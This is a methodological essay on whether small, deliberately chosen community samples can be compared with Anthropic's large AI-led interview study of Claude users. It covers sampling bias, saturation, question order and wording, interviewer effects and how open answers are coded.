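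Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American data. The Facebook survey's effective sample size was typically about 15 for the overall vaccination rate, but about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next and about 2,000 for the difference between women and men. Even so, the survey underestimated the gender gap, putting it at 5 points instead of 7.

But a bias may not stay constant even if everyone's willingness to answer does. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe a simple model in which half of the population is half as likely as the rest to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 15% of people in the model have had a dose, the survey reports 18%, and when 60% have had one, it reports 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, so the survey correctly shows a large rise but overstates it by a fifth. Bradley and colleagues object to the real survey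 partly because it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. It also ranked the states badly in March 2021, when their vaccination rates differed little, and much better in May.

Comparing two groups within Anthropic's sample is reasonable when the gap between them is large and selection probably worked in much the same way in both. The comparison of educators with the average respondent meets these conditions fairly well. The comparison of negative views of AI in Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe meets them less well, because selection probably differed between the two regions.

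Large samples are also useful for finding rare views. A view held by one person in a thousand would turn up about 80 times in 80,508 interviews if people who hold it were as likely as others to answer, and about 40 times if they were half as likely. That is enough to learn what they think and how their reasons vary, but not what share of all users agree with them. The interviews with people who wanted a romantic connection with AI could be used this way. Even a very large sample still misses people the invitation never reached.

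The answers also have to be sincere, because a small share of careless or joking respondents can outnumber the people who hold a rare view. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of respondents under 30 in a self-selected sample claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, according to the television station WPXI. The true share rounds to zero. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes a more serious case, in which a self-selected poll appeared to show that many young Americans denied the Holocaust. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, very few did. Careless or joking answers are probably less of a problem in Anthropic's interviews, where people had to put a view into words and answer follow-up questions, than on forms that need only a click.

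## What can 51 deliberately chosen people show?

Suppose researchers want to know what blind people think of AI models. If they had a complete list of the blind people in a country who use one, and drew 51 names by lot, they could work out in advance how much the interviews would tell them. For a view held by a share p of the group, the 95% margin of error with n people is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

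For 51 people, the formula gives a margin of 14 points when opinion splits evenly and about 8 points when 10% hold the view. The sociologist Mario Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, uses the same formula in reverse to find how many people a study needs. A margin of 5 points requires 385 people.

Fifty-one people are more useful for finding out whether a view occurs at all. The chance that one randomly chosen person does not hold it is 1 − p, so for 51 people:

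**chance of meeting it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)⁵¹**

| Share of the group who hold the view | Chance that at least one of 51 holds it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The formula also gives an upper limit on how common a view is when nobody voices it. If 5.7% of the group held the view, there would be only a 5% chance of not hearing it in any of the 51 interviews. Researchers who never hear it can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 6% of the group hold it. Dividing 3 by the number of interviews gives nearly the same limit.

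These chances are too high if some people keep a view to themselves. If only half of those who hold it mention it, the chance of hearing a 5% view drops from 93% to 73%, and the upper limit doubles to about 11%. Small gives the example of a student who interviews 35 randomly chosen people about immigration and wants to know whether gay and lesbian respondents think differently. She would meet three or four at best, and perhaps one or two would tell her. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, warn that a subject someone doesn't mention in an open interview may still matter to them.

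### When the 51 are not a random draw

Researchers rarely have such a list, especially for people who are stigmatised or hard to find. Even with one, many people would refuse to be interviewed. Small imagines the same student phoning 100 people at random and interviewing the 35 who are willing to talk to a stranger for two hours. He objects to calling the result representative, because she knows nothing about the people who hung up.

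If the researchers instead ask an organisation for blind people to suggest 51 members, the margin of error no longer applies to blind AI users in general. Suppose 30% of these users belong to the organisation, and 80% of members but only 20% of non-members want AI models to describe the faces in photographs. The true share is 38%. The study would find about 80%, which is 42 points too high, with a calculated margin of error of only 11 points.

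Choosing people deliberately may raise or lower the chance of hearing a view at least once. Researchers who look for people who have given up on AI will almost certainly hear why, however few there are. But if 5% of all blind users hold a view and only 1% of the organisation's members do, the chance of hearing it from 51 randomly chosen members is 40%, compared with 93% for 51 people chosen randomly from all blind users. If no member holds it, the chance is zero. Recruiting friends together also lowers the chance. If the 51 were 17 groups of three friends who always agreed with each other, the researchers would in effect have heard from 17 people, and the chance of hearing a view held by 5% would be 58%.

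The upper limit of 6% is invalid for the same reasons. A problem that none of the 51 members mentions may still be common among people who never joined.

A sample of 51 deliberately chosen people can establish that a need or harm exists, since one credible case is enough however the researchers found it. It can't rule out a need or harm, or show how common one is.

### Ways of choosing people

Researchers choose participants on purpose because some people can tell them much more about a question than others. The evaluation researcher Michael Patton listed 16 ways to do this, and a community study often combines several.

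In *maximum variation* sampling, researchers identify the main ways people differ and then look for participants who are as unlike each other as possible (*The use of purposeful sampling in a qualitative evidence synthesis*, summarizing Patton's list). Blind AI users might differ in whether they were born blind, read braille, live alone, have a job and pay for the model. Those five differences make 32 combinations, so 51 people would provide one or two for each. That is too few to compare the combinations, but a complaint that comes up in nearly all of them probably isn't peculiar to one kind of user. For *Foul wind, spirits and witchcraft*, a study of beliefs about malaria in the Gambia, researchers varied their respondents to include every social group, regardless of its place in the local hierarchy or whether its members counted as experts.

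A *typical case* shows readers what an ordinary member's experience looks like, but researchers can't infer from it what the other members think. Small's example is a 36-year-old married American woman who finished high school and earns $36,911 a year, all of which is average or usual. Interviewing her would not reveal what Americans think about Turkey joining the European Union, even with another 200 hours of interviews.

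*Extreme cases* are people with very unusual experiences, such as a blind programmer who does her whole job through an AI model, or a man who deleted his account after one bad answer. They can reveal what separates success from failure, but they are hard to recognise. Van Rijnsoever (2017) points out in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* that researchers can only pick out extremes if they already know the whole population.

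*Key informants* know a lot because of their position. Someone who teaches blind people to use their phones may have watched hundreds of them try a chatbot and can describe problems that no single user would notice. But she can only report what her pupils let her see, and people who never ask for lessons may have different problems.

In *snowball* recruitment, each participant suggests others. According to *An integrative review on methodological considerations in mental health research*, researchers often use it to find people with mental illness, who are hard to reach in other ways. Small guesses that his student might have got interviews with 75 out of 100 people through personal introductions, compared with 35 through cold calls. Critics object that people who recommend each other belong to the same social circle. Small answers that refusals bias the cold-called sample too. This is a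 fair defence of snowballing as a way to find people, but neither sample is suitable for estimating how common a view is.

### How many interviews are enough?

Qualitative researchers most often justify the size of a purposive sample by *saturation*, the point at which new interviews stop adding themes. Guest and colleagues tested how soon this happens, using interviews with 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. The interviewers asked how the women talked about sex and how honestly people would answer researchers' questions about it. After every six interviews, the team updated its codebook, the list of categories it used to sort the answers. The first six interviews produced 80 categories and the next six another 20. The remaining 48 interviews added only 14.

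After twelve interviews, the team had found 97% of the categories that proved most frequent, but 82% of the least frequent. A community study looking for rare needs therefore has reason to continue well beyond twelve interviews.

Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles on saturation, 17 of which used real data. Studies usually reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews. However, 18 of the 22 datasets they compared came from fairly uniform groups, such as patients with the same disease. In two such groups, researchers found about 90% of the themes within 11 to 14 interviews, but in a more varied group of women in Kenya and South Africa, they had found only about 80% after 16. Researchers who looked for broad themes across four countries needed 20 to 40 interviews. Understanding an issue also takes more interviews than noticing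 it. In one study of HIV care, researchers found 91% of the themes in nine interviews but needed 16 to 24 to understand what patients meant by them.

By these standards, 51 interviews are plenty for a narrow question about one fairly uniform group. Guest and colleagues suggest about twelve people for each group that researchers want to compare, so 51 people would be enough for four groups, but not for each of the 32 kinds of blind user.

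Researchers can reach saturation without hearing from the whole community. The more alike the participants are, the sooner they start repeating each other. A study that recruits only an organisation's most contented members will reach saturation quickly, because it leaves out the people who would have said something new.

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to the idea of saturation, at least for the kind of analysis they practise. They argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them in the interviews, so a further reading can always produce a new one. They also suspect that studies reach saturation early because their categories are coarse. If a team asks everyone about the effect of an illness and then counts "effect of the illness" as a theme, it is almost certain to reach saturation.

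Guest and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that other analysts could find new themes in their interviews, and claim only that the same team, with the same methods and aims, probably wouldn't. That defence is reasonable when a study aims to list fairly concrete things, such as the tasks blind people want help with, but weaker when it aims to understand what independence means to them. Saturation also depends on how finely a team divides its themes, so two teams that both report it may have learned very different amounts.

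Malterud and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, proposed *information power* as an alternative. The more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methodology guide, lists five things that affect this. A study can manage with fewer people if:

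1. its aim is narrow;
2. its participants have the specific experience in question;
3. it builds on an established theory;
4. the interviews go into depth;
5. it analyses individual cases closely instead of comparing many.

Fifty-one people would be a good sample for long interviews about why blind people stop using a particular app, but a poor one for short questionnaires about what disabled people want from AI.

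Researchers who use information power have to explain why their sample size suits their question, which those who say "we reached saturation" often don't do. But information power doesn't provide a number, and a team could use it to defend almost any size. Braun and Clarke prefer it to saturation, and remark that the name "information power" sounds concrete enough to satisfy reviewers who want a measurement. They suspect that many researchers choose a sample size based on time, money and what a journal will accept, and mention saturation afterwards. In *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, Sim, Saunders and colleagues criticize fixing the number in advance, which they consider inherently problematic when the analysis relies heavily on interpretation.

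### Generalising to explanations

The best-known argument for drawing wider conclusions from a few chosen people comes from Robert Yin, a writer on case study methods, who compares case studies to experiments. Scientists usually trust an experimental result because others have repeated it under different conditions, not because the people in the laboratory were typical. In a passage quoted by the website BetterEvaluation, Yin writes that case studies are generalisable "to theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes". Researchers show how their findings bear on a theory, then use the theory to identify other situations where the same thing might happen.

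Small applies this to interviews and explains which conclusions it allows. The better kind has the form "when X happens, whether Y follows depends on W", where the interviews have shown how W affects the outcome. It still needs testing, but there is a reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. It would be a mistake to conclude that most blind people give up on a model after a refusal because most of the 51 did, since that relies only on the hope that the 51 are like the rest.

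Small recommends reaching such a conclusion by choosing each participant based on the previous interviews. Suppose a blind man who lives alone says that he gave up on a model after it refused to describe a photograph of his daughter. The researchers might then suspect that people give up when nobody sighted is around to help.

1. They look for other people who live alone and have met a refusal, to see whether the same thing happened. Yin and Small call this literal replication.
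2. They look for people with a sighted partner, who should have reacted differently. This is theoretical replication.
3. One of these people has given up too, because he hates asking his wife to describe things. The researchers revise their explanation: what matters is whether people feel able to ask for help, and not whether help is available.
4. They continue with new cases and sharper questions until the interviews stop changing the explanation.

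Small's team used a version of this method to study how mothers with children in New York daycare centres became friends. After a few dozen interviews with rich and poor mothers of several ethnic groups, the team had found six or seven ways this happened, such as through fundraisers and compulsory meetings, and later interviews added no others.

This method can't show what percentage of the community an explanation fits. If it fits 34 of the 51 cases, that doesn't mean it holds for two-thirds of the community, because the researchers picked some people to see whether it would fail. Small suggests the term "set of cases" instead of "sample".

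A sceptic might object that this reasoning could excuse any sample. A company could interview 51 delighted customers and answer every criticism by saying that it is generalising to theory. The process it found might also depend on something all 51 have in common, such as having taken the same training course. Lucas concludes that interviews with conventionally chosen samples can at best prove that something exists.

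But Small's method has its own standards, and the sample of delighted customers does not meet them. He considers the 35 people in his imaginary student's study a weak selection even by the logic of case studies, because she did not use what she learned from one interview to choose the next person. Yin wants researchers to test rival explanations, and thinks a finding becomes far stronger when separate case studies agree. So researchers can claim an explanation only if they looked for people who might have refuted it.

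### Differences within a community and the people who speak for it

Members of a community may have little in common beyond the trait that defines it. In the Nigerian interviews, Guest and colleagues had to add new categories for women on a college campus, who typically did not call themselves sex workers or their partners clients. They would have missed this if they had recruited only in brothels. Similarly, someone who lost her sight at 75 may not think of herself as part of a blind community, and an organisation for blind people may never have heard of her.

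A *gatekeeper* is a person or organisation whose help researchers need to reach participants, such as a charity, an online forum moderator or a care home manager. People who have reason to distrust researchers may talk to one if somebody they know vouches for her. This is partly why the researchers in the Gambia used personal referrals.

But gatekeepers also affect what researchers hear. A charity can only suggest people it knows, and it may prefer members who are articulate and get on well with its staff. Those members may have picked up opinions and even phrases from the charity's meetings, so the 51 interviews may contain fewer independent views than they seem to. They may also avoid criticising the charity if they think it will find out.

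Some standard advice makes this worse. *African Primary Care Research*, a guide to interviewing, recommends choosing people who are known for their opinions and not afraid to voice them over people who are quiet or withdrawn. For snowball recruitment, it suggests asking participants to name others with strong views. This produces informative interviews and is sensible if the aim is to collect the range of arguments. After a few rounds, though, the study may consist of the most outspoken people in the community. The quieter people it leaves out may be content, or they may have the most to lose by complaining.

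Recruitment by advocates adds another bias. When a group surveys people about an issue it campaigns on, as FLARE did with people who have AI companions, those who disagree with the campaign have less reason to take part. Advocates may still know about harms that outsiders have missed, and a well-documented case is real even if a campaigner found it. Their stake in the result matters much more for claims about how common a view is or about what nobody said. A finding that contradicts the group's position is more convincing, because the recruitment probably made that finding less likely.

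Researchers can reduce these biases. They might recruit through several organisations that disagree with each other, and reserve 17 of the 51 places for people who belong to none. They can ask a charity to forward the invitation to every member instead of choosing whom to suggest, and ask each participant to recommend someone who sees things differently. If members and non-members then give similar reasons for what they want, the gatekeeper probably hasn't distorted those reasons much, though the percentages would still be unreliable.

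### What a report on 51 people should disclose

Readers can check little of this unless the researchers describe what they did, and many don't. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* (Vasileiou et al., 2018) examined 15 years of interview studies in health journals. Hennink and Kaiser report that the vast majority gave no reason for their sample size. Of those that did, 55% cited saturation, but none of these supported the claim with evidence from the study itself. Checklists may encourage this. According to Braun and Clarke, a widely used one for health research covers only whether the researchers discussed saturation.

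A report on 51 people should state:

- **The target population**, and which parts of it no participant came from.
- **How the participants came to take part**: how many came through each organisation, through friends or through an open invitation, and how many people refused or dropped out. Small considers refusals critical and notes that studies often bury them.
- **Who chose them and why**, who paid for the study, and whether the organisations involved campaign on the subject.
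- **Why the researchers stopped at 51.** If the money ran out, they should say so. If they relied on saturation, they should define it and show how many new themes each batch of interviews added. One published rule is to analyse ten interviews and stop after three more in a row have added nothing.
- **What they asked**, and which questions changed along the way.
- **The people who did not fit the explanation**, and what the researchers did to find them.
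- **Counts instead of percentages.** One person in 51 is 2 percentage points, and "nine people" is harder to mistake for an estimate of the community than "18%". A margin of error does not belong in the report unless the researchers drew people at random.

Full disclosure can conflict with confidentiality, since members of a small community may recognise each other from a few details. Ethics boards often require researchers to conceal identities, and Small complains that this makes descriptions so abstract that readers assume the place studied is typical. Publishing separate totals for age, occupation and type of blindness partly solves the problem, because it doesn't reveal which characteristics belong to the same person.

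## Were the two groups asked the same thing?

Two groups that hold the same views can seem to disagree if researchers ask them different questions. Anthropic's interviewer let people name their own hopes and worries. A community study often asks directly about the subject that prompted it.

### Anthropic's questions

Anthropic quotes three main questions, which the interviewer asked in this order:

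1. "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"
2. "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?"
3. Are there any ways of developing AI that would be "contrary to your vision or what you value?"

At least three participants have published their transcripts, and the wording in them is slightly different. Claude asked each of them to "tell me about a time" when AI had felt like a step towards their vision, rather than asking whether AI had ever taken one. Someone with no such experience would have had to contradict the interviewer. If Claude used this wording with most people, the figure of 81% who said yes may be somewhat too high.

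Claude made up the follow-up questions as it went along. In the transcript *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual effects artist with ADHD wished for an assistant that would plan their schedule and buy groceries without prompting. Claude asked what larger hope was behind this, then suggested that the deeper goal was to "free up mental bandwidth", and the artist agreed. The summary was fair, but people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment in which 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. When the researchers reversed the statement for a comparable group, only 43% disagreed with it. The two figures should have been the same if respondents had no tendency to agree.

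The follow-up questions also differed for benefits and harms. Claude asked all three participants for an example of AI helping them, but it asked only the developer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* whether the harm they feared had already happened. Anthropic found that 91% of people who mentioned AI's benefits for learning had experienced them, but only 46% of those who worried about losing mental skills had seen that happen. It takes this and similar gaps as a sign that the benefits are more grounded in experience than the harms. Part of the gap could come from asking everyone about good experiences but only some people about bad ones. Three transcripts are too few to tell how often this happened, and some people described harms without being asked, as the artist did in saying that clients were now using AI for the small jobs that used to pay the bills.

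### Asking about hopes first

Anthropic's third question prompts people to think of concerns that conflict with their own hopes. Someone who hopes AI will teach her Spanish will probably think of ways it could make her lazy before she thinks of autonomous weapons. The words "or what you value" allow for other worries, but people may not raise them.

In *what the ai*, another published transcript, a game developer wished for an AI partner to help with 3D modelling. When asked what would go against this, they talked about AI-generated art replacing human creativity. They brought up chatbots flattering people too much, which they said could lead some users to psychosis, only when Claude asked at the end whether there was anything else. The other developer also mentioned their bad experience with a chatbot only in answer to that final question.

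Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, avoided part of this problem in a pilot survey of 282 people in six countries. They too asked what people would create with a magic wand, and then how that imagined system could put someone at risk. But they had first asked how existing AI systems might put the participant at risk, so people could raise a worry unrelated to their wish.

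Anthropic acknowledges that the order of its questions may have led people to dwell on the positive, and on tensions between their hopes and fears. For example, it found that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that if the interview's structure had produced such links, they would be about equally strong for every subject, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3 times. That is good evidence that the structure isn't the only cause, but it could still have strengthened all the links. Anthropic could test this by asking a random half of respondents about their concerns first.

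The order of questions can change people's answers. In a 2008 experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country if the pollster had just asked about President Bush, compared with 78% otherwise. Such effects are hard to predict, though. Kalton and Schuman report that many experiments found none, even with closely related questions.

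### Volunteering a worry or picking it from a list

Anthropic's own Public Record shows how much the format may matter. YouGov collected the answers between 1 November and 11 December 2025, so it overlapped with the interviews. The survey covered internet users aged 16 and over in every US state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state, and the results are weighted to match the population.

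Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged the ones that concerned them, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted them as worried unless they chose the lowest point, so the figures include people who were only "somewhat worried".

| Subject | Raised in the open interviews | Worried when shown the list |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% | 56% |
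| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |

Each of the 20 harms worried at least a quarter of Americans. In the interviews, only one concern, unreliability, reached a quarter.

The interviews and the Public Record also covered different people, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the format alone. Comparing more similar people narrows the gap on jobs from 42 percentage points to 29. Among North Americans in the interviews, 24.6% raised jobs or the economy, while 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day worried about job loss. The remaining gap may still partly reflect differences between Claude users who accepted an interview and other people who use AI at work. But the interview category also included inequality and stagnant wages, which should have raised its figure. The format probably explains much of the remaining gap, but nobody can say exactly how much.

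The ratio between the two kinds of figure also varies by topic, so one cannot be reliably converted into the other. The figure from the list was 2.9 times as high as the one from the interviews for jobs, and 3.8 times as high for misinformation.

### Experiments that change only the question

In a *split-sample experiment*, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and give each a different version of a question. Any difference larger than chance must come from the wording or format, because the groups are otherwise alike.

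After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. The economy was the choice of 58% of those who heard pollsters read out five issues, but of only 35% of those who answered in their own words. The list also discouraged other answers. Only 8% of the people who heard it gave an answer that wasn't on it, while 43% of those who answered freely did.

Kalton and Schuman describe a similar experiment from 1979 by Schuman and the sociologist Stanley Presser, who asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some answered in their own words, and others chose from a card with five options.

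| What people preferred | Chose it from the card | Said it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment (unprompted: stimulating work) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement (unprompted: promotion) | 17.2% | 1.8% |

Yet the shares who cared most about pay or about not being fired were almost the same in both versions. Nearly 60% of the free answers didn't fit any option on the card, and many of these were about pleasant work or good conditions. Schuman and Presser then rewrote the card using the free answers and tried twice more. Differences remained, and the new options still covered only 58% of what people said unprompted.

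The format even changed how groups compared. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement when using the card, but not in the free answers. A fair comparison therefore requires asking both groups the same question, but a different format might still have led to a different conclusion.

Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that answers to a well-designed list are sometimes more valid than answers to an open question, so open questions aren't always the better way to learn what people think. In a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, they also warn that the phrasing of an open question can constrain answers in ways its author didn't intend.

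Anthropic's magic wand question may be an example, because it asks what AI would do "for you". Someone who cares more about a cure for cancer than about her inbox might still talk about her inbox. In the interviews, 9.4% mainly hoped for changes to society, including cures for diseases. The Public Record let Americans pick three of 17 possible hopes for AI, and 48% picked curing diseases and 36% helping people with disabilities. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular choices, although personal transformation, which includes emotional support, was the second most common hope in the interviews. The populations differ here too, but people choosing from the list were also picking hopes for AI in general rather than help with their own lives.

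### When only the small group hears a direct question

People who don't mention a concern may still have it. They may have forgotten it, thought it too obvious to mention, or stopped after two worries because they wanted to finish. Anthropic counted unreliability among the concerns of 26.7% of its respondents, but 37% talked somewhere in the interview about unreliable answers hindering good decisions. Anthropic measured these separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some people evidently discussed the problem without naming it as a concern.

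*What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) used American political surveys to test whether open questions mostly measure how articulate people are. Almost everyone answered them, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested rather than unable. This makes it more plausible that many of the 11% who voiced no concern to Anthropic really had none that mattered much to them. It doesn't tell us whether someone who talked about jobs also worried about surveillance.

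Direct questions can err in the opposite direction by producing opinions that people didn't have before. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about proposed laws that hardly anyone would have heard of, and 30% gave an opinion anyway. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, no more than 10% gave an opinion.

If a community study asks directly about something that the large survey left people to volunteer, the community will probably look more concerned even if it isn't. At the rates Pew found in its election experiment, about 30 out of 51 people would choose the economy from a list, and about 18 would name it unprompted. Two communities with identical views would therefore appear 23 points apart if only one of them was given the list.

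Question wording can widen such a gap. In a 2005 Pew survey, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors assist these patients in "committing suicide". People with AI companions would probably object more if asked about "censorship" than about "safeguards".

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking the 51 people Anthropic's open questions, in Anthropic's order, before any direct ones. The order matters because, as Pew notes, people answering an open question are much more likely to mention things that earlier questions brought up. Researchers could then compare the open answers with the large survey's. The direct answers would show what else the community cares about once someone raises it, but to compare those, researchers would have to ask other users the same direct questions.

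### Who asks the questions

Claude introduced itself to participants as an AI from Anthropic and told them the company would use their answers to build Claude. After its earlier test with 1,250 workers, Anthropic listed *demand characteristics* as a limitation. These are cues that lead participants to behave as they think the researcher wants or expects. A person might criticize AI less when talking to one, or exaggerate a problem in the hope that Anthropic will fix it.

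Some people felt free to criticise. At the end of the interview, the visual effects artist told Anthropic's staff that they "don't know everything" and asked whether their "inflated self importance" left room for a single mother doing data entry. In the test, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the conversation at least 5 out of 7. But these participants had agreed to talk to an AI, and they could have enjoyed the interview without being candid.

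Human interviewers also cause errors. Pew reports that people understate their drinking, drug use and racial bias, and that wanting to look good can affect their answers more when an interviewer is present than when they fill in a form alone. Someone in love with a chatbot might therefore find it easier to say so to a chatbot than to a human stranger.

An interviewer from the community may learn even more. A blind interviewer won't need an explanation of how a screen reader works, and may hear about frustrations that participants would expect a sighted stranger to dismiss. But participants may hide opinions that are unpopular in their community, especially if they and the interviewer have friends in common. If an AI interviews the large sample and a community member interviews the small sample of 51, any difference in how openly people spoke will look like a difference in opinion.

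Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, tested AI interviewers on a different subject, migration. They randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to talk with an AI by voice, by typing, or by whichever they preferred. Participants then filled in a standard questionnaire on the same subject. Only 571 people remained in the analysis, because the team could not match about a quarter of participants' interviews to their questionnaires and others dropped out, especially people who had to use voice.

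People who finished the interview rated the AI as polite, clear and impartial, and a large majority thought the interview captured their views better than the questionnaire. Many would still choose the questionnaire next time. The interviews also revealed differences that the questionnaire missed. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, were just over a point apart on an 11-point scale of attitudes to immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. This supports using AI interviews to study how people reason about a subject.

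People who spoke averaged about 609 words, compared with 300 for those who typed, and typed answers got shorter after about the tenth turn. In the three published Anthropic transcripts, Claude asked about concerns in its seventh to ninth message, and whether there was anything else in its eleventh to fourteenth. Tired participants may well have put less effort into answering the last question, which prompted the worry about flattery.

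Wuttke and colleagues did not compare AI interviewers with human ones. They cite earlier work in which AI interviewers performed about as well as students but got less detailed answers than experts did. A study of migration also does not show whether people hold back when an AI asks them about AI, let alone about the company that made it.

The team also found a difficulty for anyone who wants to repeat Anthropic's interview with a small community. Shortly before the study, they tried replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5. With the prompts written for GPT-4o, GPT-5 asked too many follow-up questions and made the interviews far too long, so the team went back to the older model. Researchers who gave 51 people Anthropic's questions but used a different model might therefore conduct a noticeably different interview.

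### Whether the questions mean the same to everyone

A comparison also requires *measurement equivalence*, which means that a question or category has the same meaning in both groups. This can fail even when everyone hears the same words. Kalton and Schuman describe a study in which researchers asked 246 people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on television news. Very few knew what "proportion" meant, and only one knew how to work it out.

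Translation adds further risks, and Anthropic's respondents used 70 languages. While preparing a pilot that asked about stories people had heard about AI, Tahaei and colleagues learned that in Japan "stories" could suggest either real events or gossip. A Japanese respondent might then report a rumour where a British one reports something that happened to a colleague. Tahaei and colleagues eventually surveyed only people fluent in English, which makes the wording easier to control but leaves out most people in many countries.

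A survey can also be accurate for the majority but not for a minority. Tahaei and colleagues cite British surveys that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% in one and 6% in another. The results for people who identified as European showed no such discrepancy, so checking only the majority's answers would have given no reason to distrust either figure for Bangladeshi women.

Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported surveys of the public about AI, mostly published between 2022 and early 2024. They concluded that such surveys are prone to Western assumptions about ethics and values. The median sample was 607 people, and 14 of the papers claimed to have representative samples. But 38 did not report testing their materials before collecting data, and only six had an author from the Global South. In 11 papers, no author was from the countries where the study took place.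 Some teams may have tested their questions without reporting it, and an author's current address doesn't reveal where they grew up. The review also left out research that companies published themselves, and it covers work from before the large AI-led interview studies. Still, if most researchers didn't check how people understood their questions, some of the national differences they reported may have been differences in interpretation.

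Pew tests new questions through focus groups and *cognitive interviews*, in which people explain how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. A few such interviews with members of the small community, and a few with other users, would be a simple precaution before comparing the two groups. A blind man who uses AI to read his post might say it makes him independent, because he no longer has to ask a neighbour. "Dependency" may mean something different to him than to a student who uses AI to write essays.

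The Public Record suggests that the word "dependency" needs particular care. Only about a fifth of Americans who worried about cognitive dependency said that losing access to AI tomorrow would disrupt their lives significantly, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about it. A high level of worry about dependency in a community would therefore be poor evidence that its members depend on AI.

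## Were the open answers sorted in the same way?

Even if two groups hear the same question, someone still has to turn their answers into percentages. Researchers usually do this in five steps:

1. They divide the text into units, which may be whole interviews, single answers or single sentences.
2. They write a codebook, with a definition for each category.
3. They assign each unit to one or more categories. Researchers call this *coding*, although it has nothing to do with software.
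4. Two or more coders, human or AI, sort some of the same answers independently and compare results.
5. They count.

Some teams take their categories from a theory or an earlier study. They can then apply the same list to two groups, but an answer that fits none of the categories gets lost or put in an unsuitable one. Other teams build their categories from the answers. In *thematic analysis*, a common way of doing this, researchers read everything, label passages that seem to matter, group the labels into broader themes, and then check the themes against the text. The resulting categories suit the people who were interviewed, which makes it harder to compare groups. Fifty-one blind users and 80,508 Claude users would almost certainly produce two different lists.

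AI models can apply a codebook quickly but seem to be worse at writing one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale gave survey answers to a model one at a time and let it maintain its own list of categories. The list was useful at first, but as the model read more answers, the categories became too broad or repeated each other, and the model rarely corrected them.

### One main hope, several concerns

Anthropic had Claude classify its interviews, following instructions for assigning categories. Each person could be assigned only one main hope but several concerns, and this rule alone can change the ranking of hopes.

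An invented answer might read, "I'd have it deal with the bills and the school forms so that I get my evenings back, and then I could finally learn Portuguese." This fits three of Anthropic's categories: life management, time freedom, and learning and growth. If Claude can pick only one, it might reasonably pick time freedom. Suppose four people out of ten give this answer, three want only help running their lives, and three want only to learn.

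| Hope | One category per person | Every category that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Time freedom | 40% | 40% |
| Life management | 30% | 70% |
| Learning and growth | 30% | 70% |

Time freedom drops from first place to last, even though people's answers are the same. If a community study counted every hope people mentioned and compared its figures with Anthropic's, the community would seem to want almost everything more than other users do.

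Anthropic's figures show how large the effect could be. Time freedom was the main hope of 11.1% of respondents, but half of all respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit somewhere in the interview. Emotional support was the main thing AI had done for 6.1%, while 16% mentioned it as a benefit. The definitions also differed, so the rule doesn't explain all of either gap.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes an earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude, in which human raters struggled to agree on one topic per conversation. In a single conversation about a bad week at work, someone might want advice about a colleague, coaching on promotion and help with burnout. Anthropic therefore allowed several topics per conversation.

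There is still a case for allowing only one hope, because it shows what people put first and the interviewer had asked what lay behind their first answer. But small changes in sorting could change the order of the less common hopes. Financial independence (9.7%) and learning (8.4%) would have swapped places if Claude had sorted about 530 borderline answers differently, out of more than 80,000.

How a scale is divided matters too. Claude rated each interview's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted the 67% rated 5 or above as positive and the other 33% as negative. The negative group therefore apparently includes people at the neutral midpoint. For productivity, Anthropic's analysis of the economic answers used a different seven-point scale, with 1 for "less productive", 2 for no change and 3 to 7 for increasing levels of improvement. The average was 5.1. A community study that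 put "no change" in the middle of its scale could not compare its average with that one.

Sometimes the definition makes little difference. Anthropic measured worries about work in three ways and got 22.3% for jobs and the economy, 18% for economic displacement, and about a fifth when it went through the interviews again for the economic analysis.

### Do two readers agree?

Simple agreement between coders can be misleading, because two people who rarely use a category will agree most of the time by default. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

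**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

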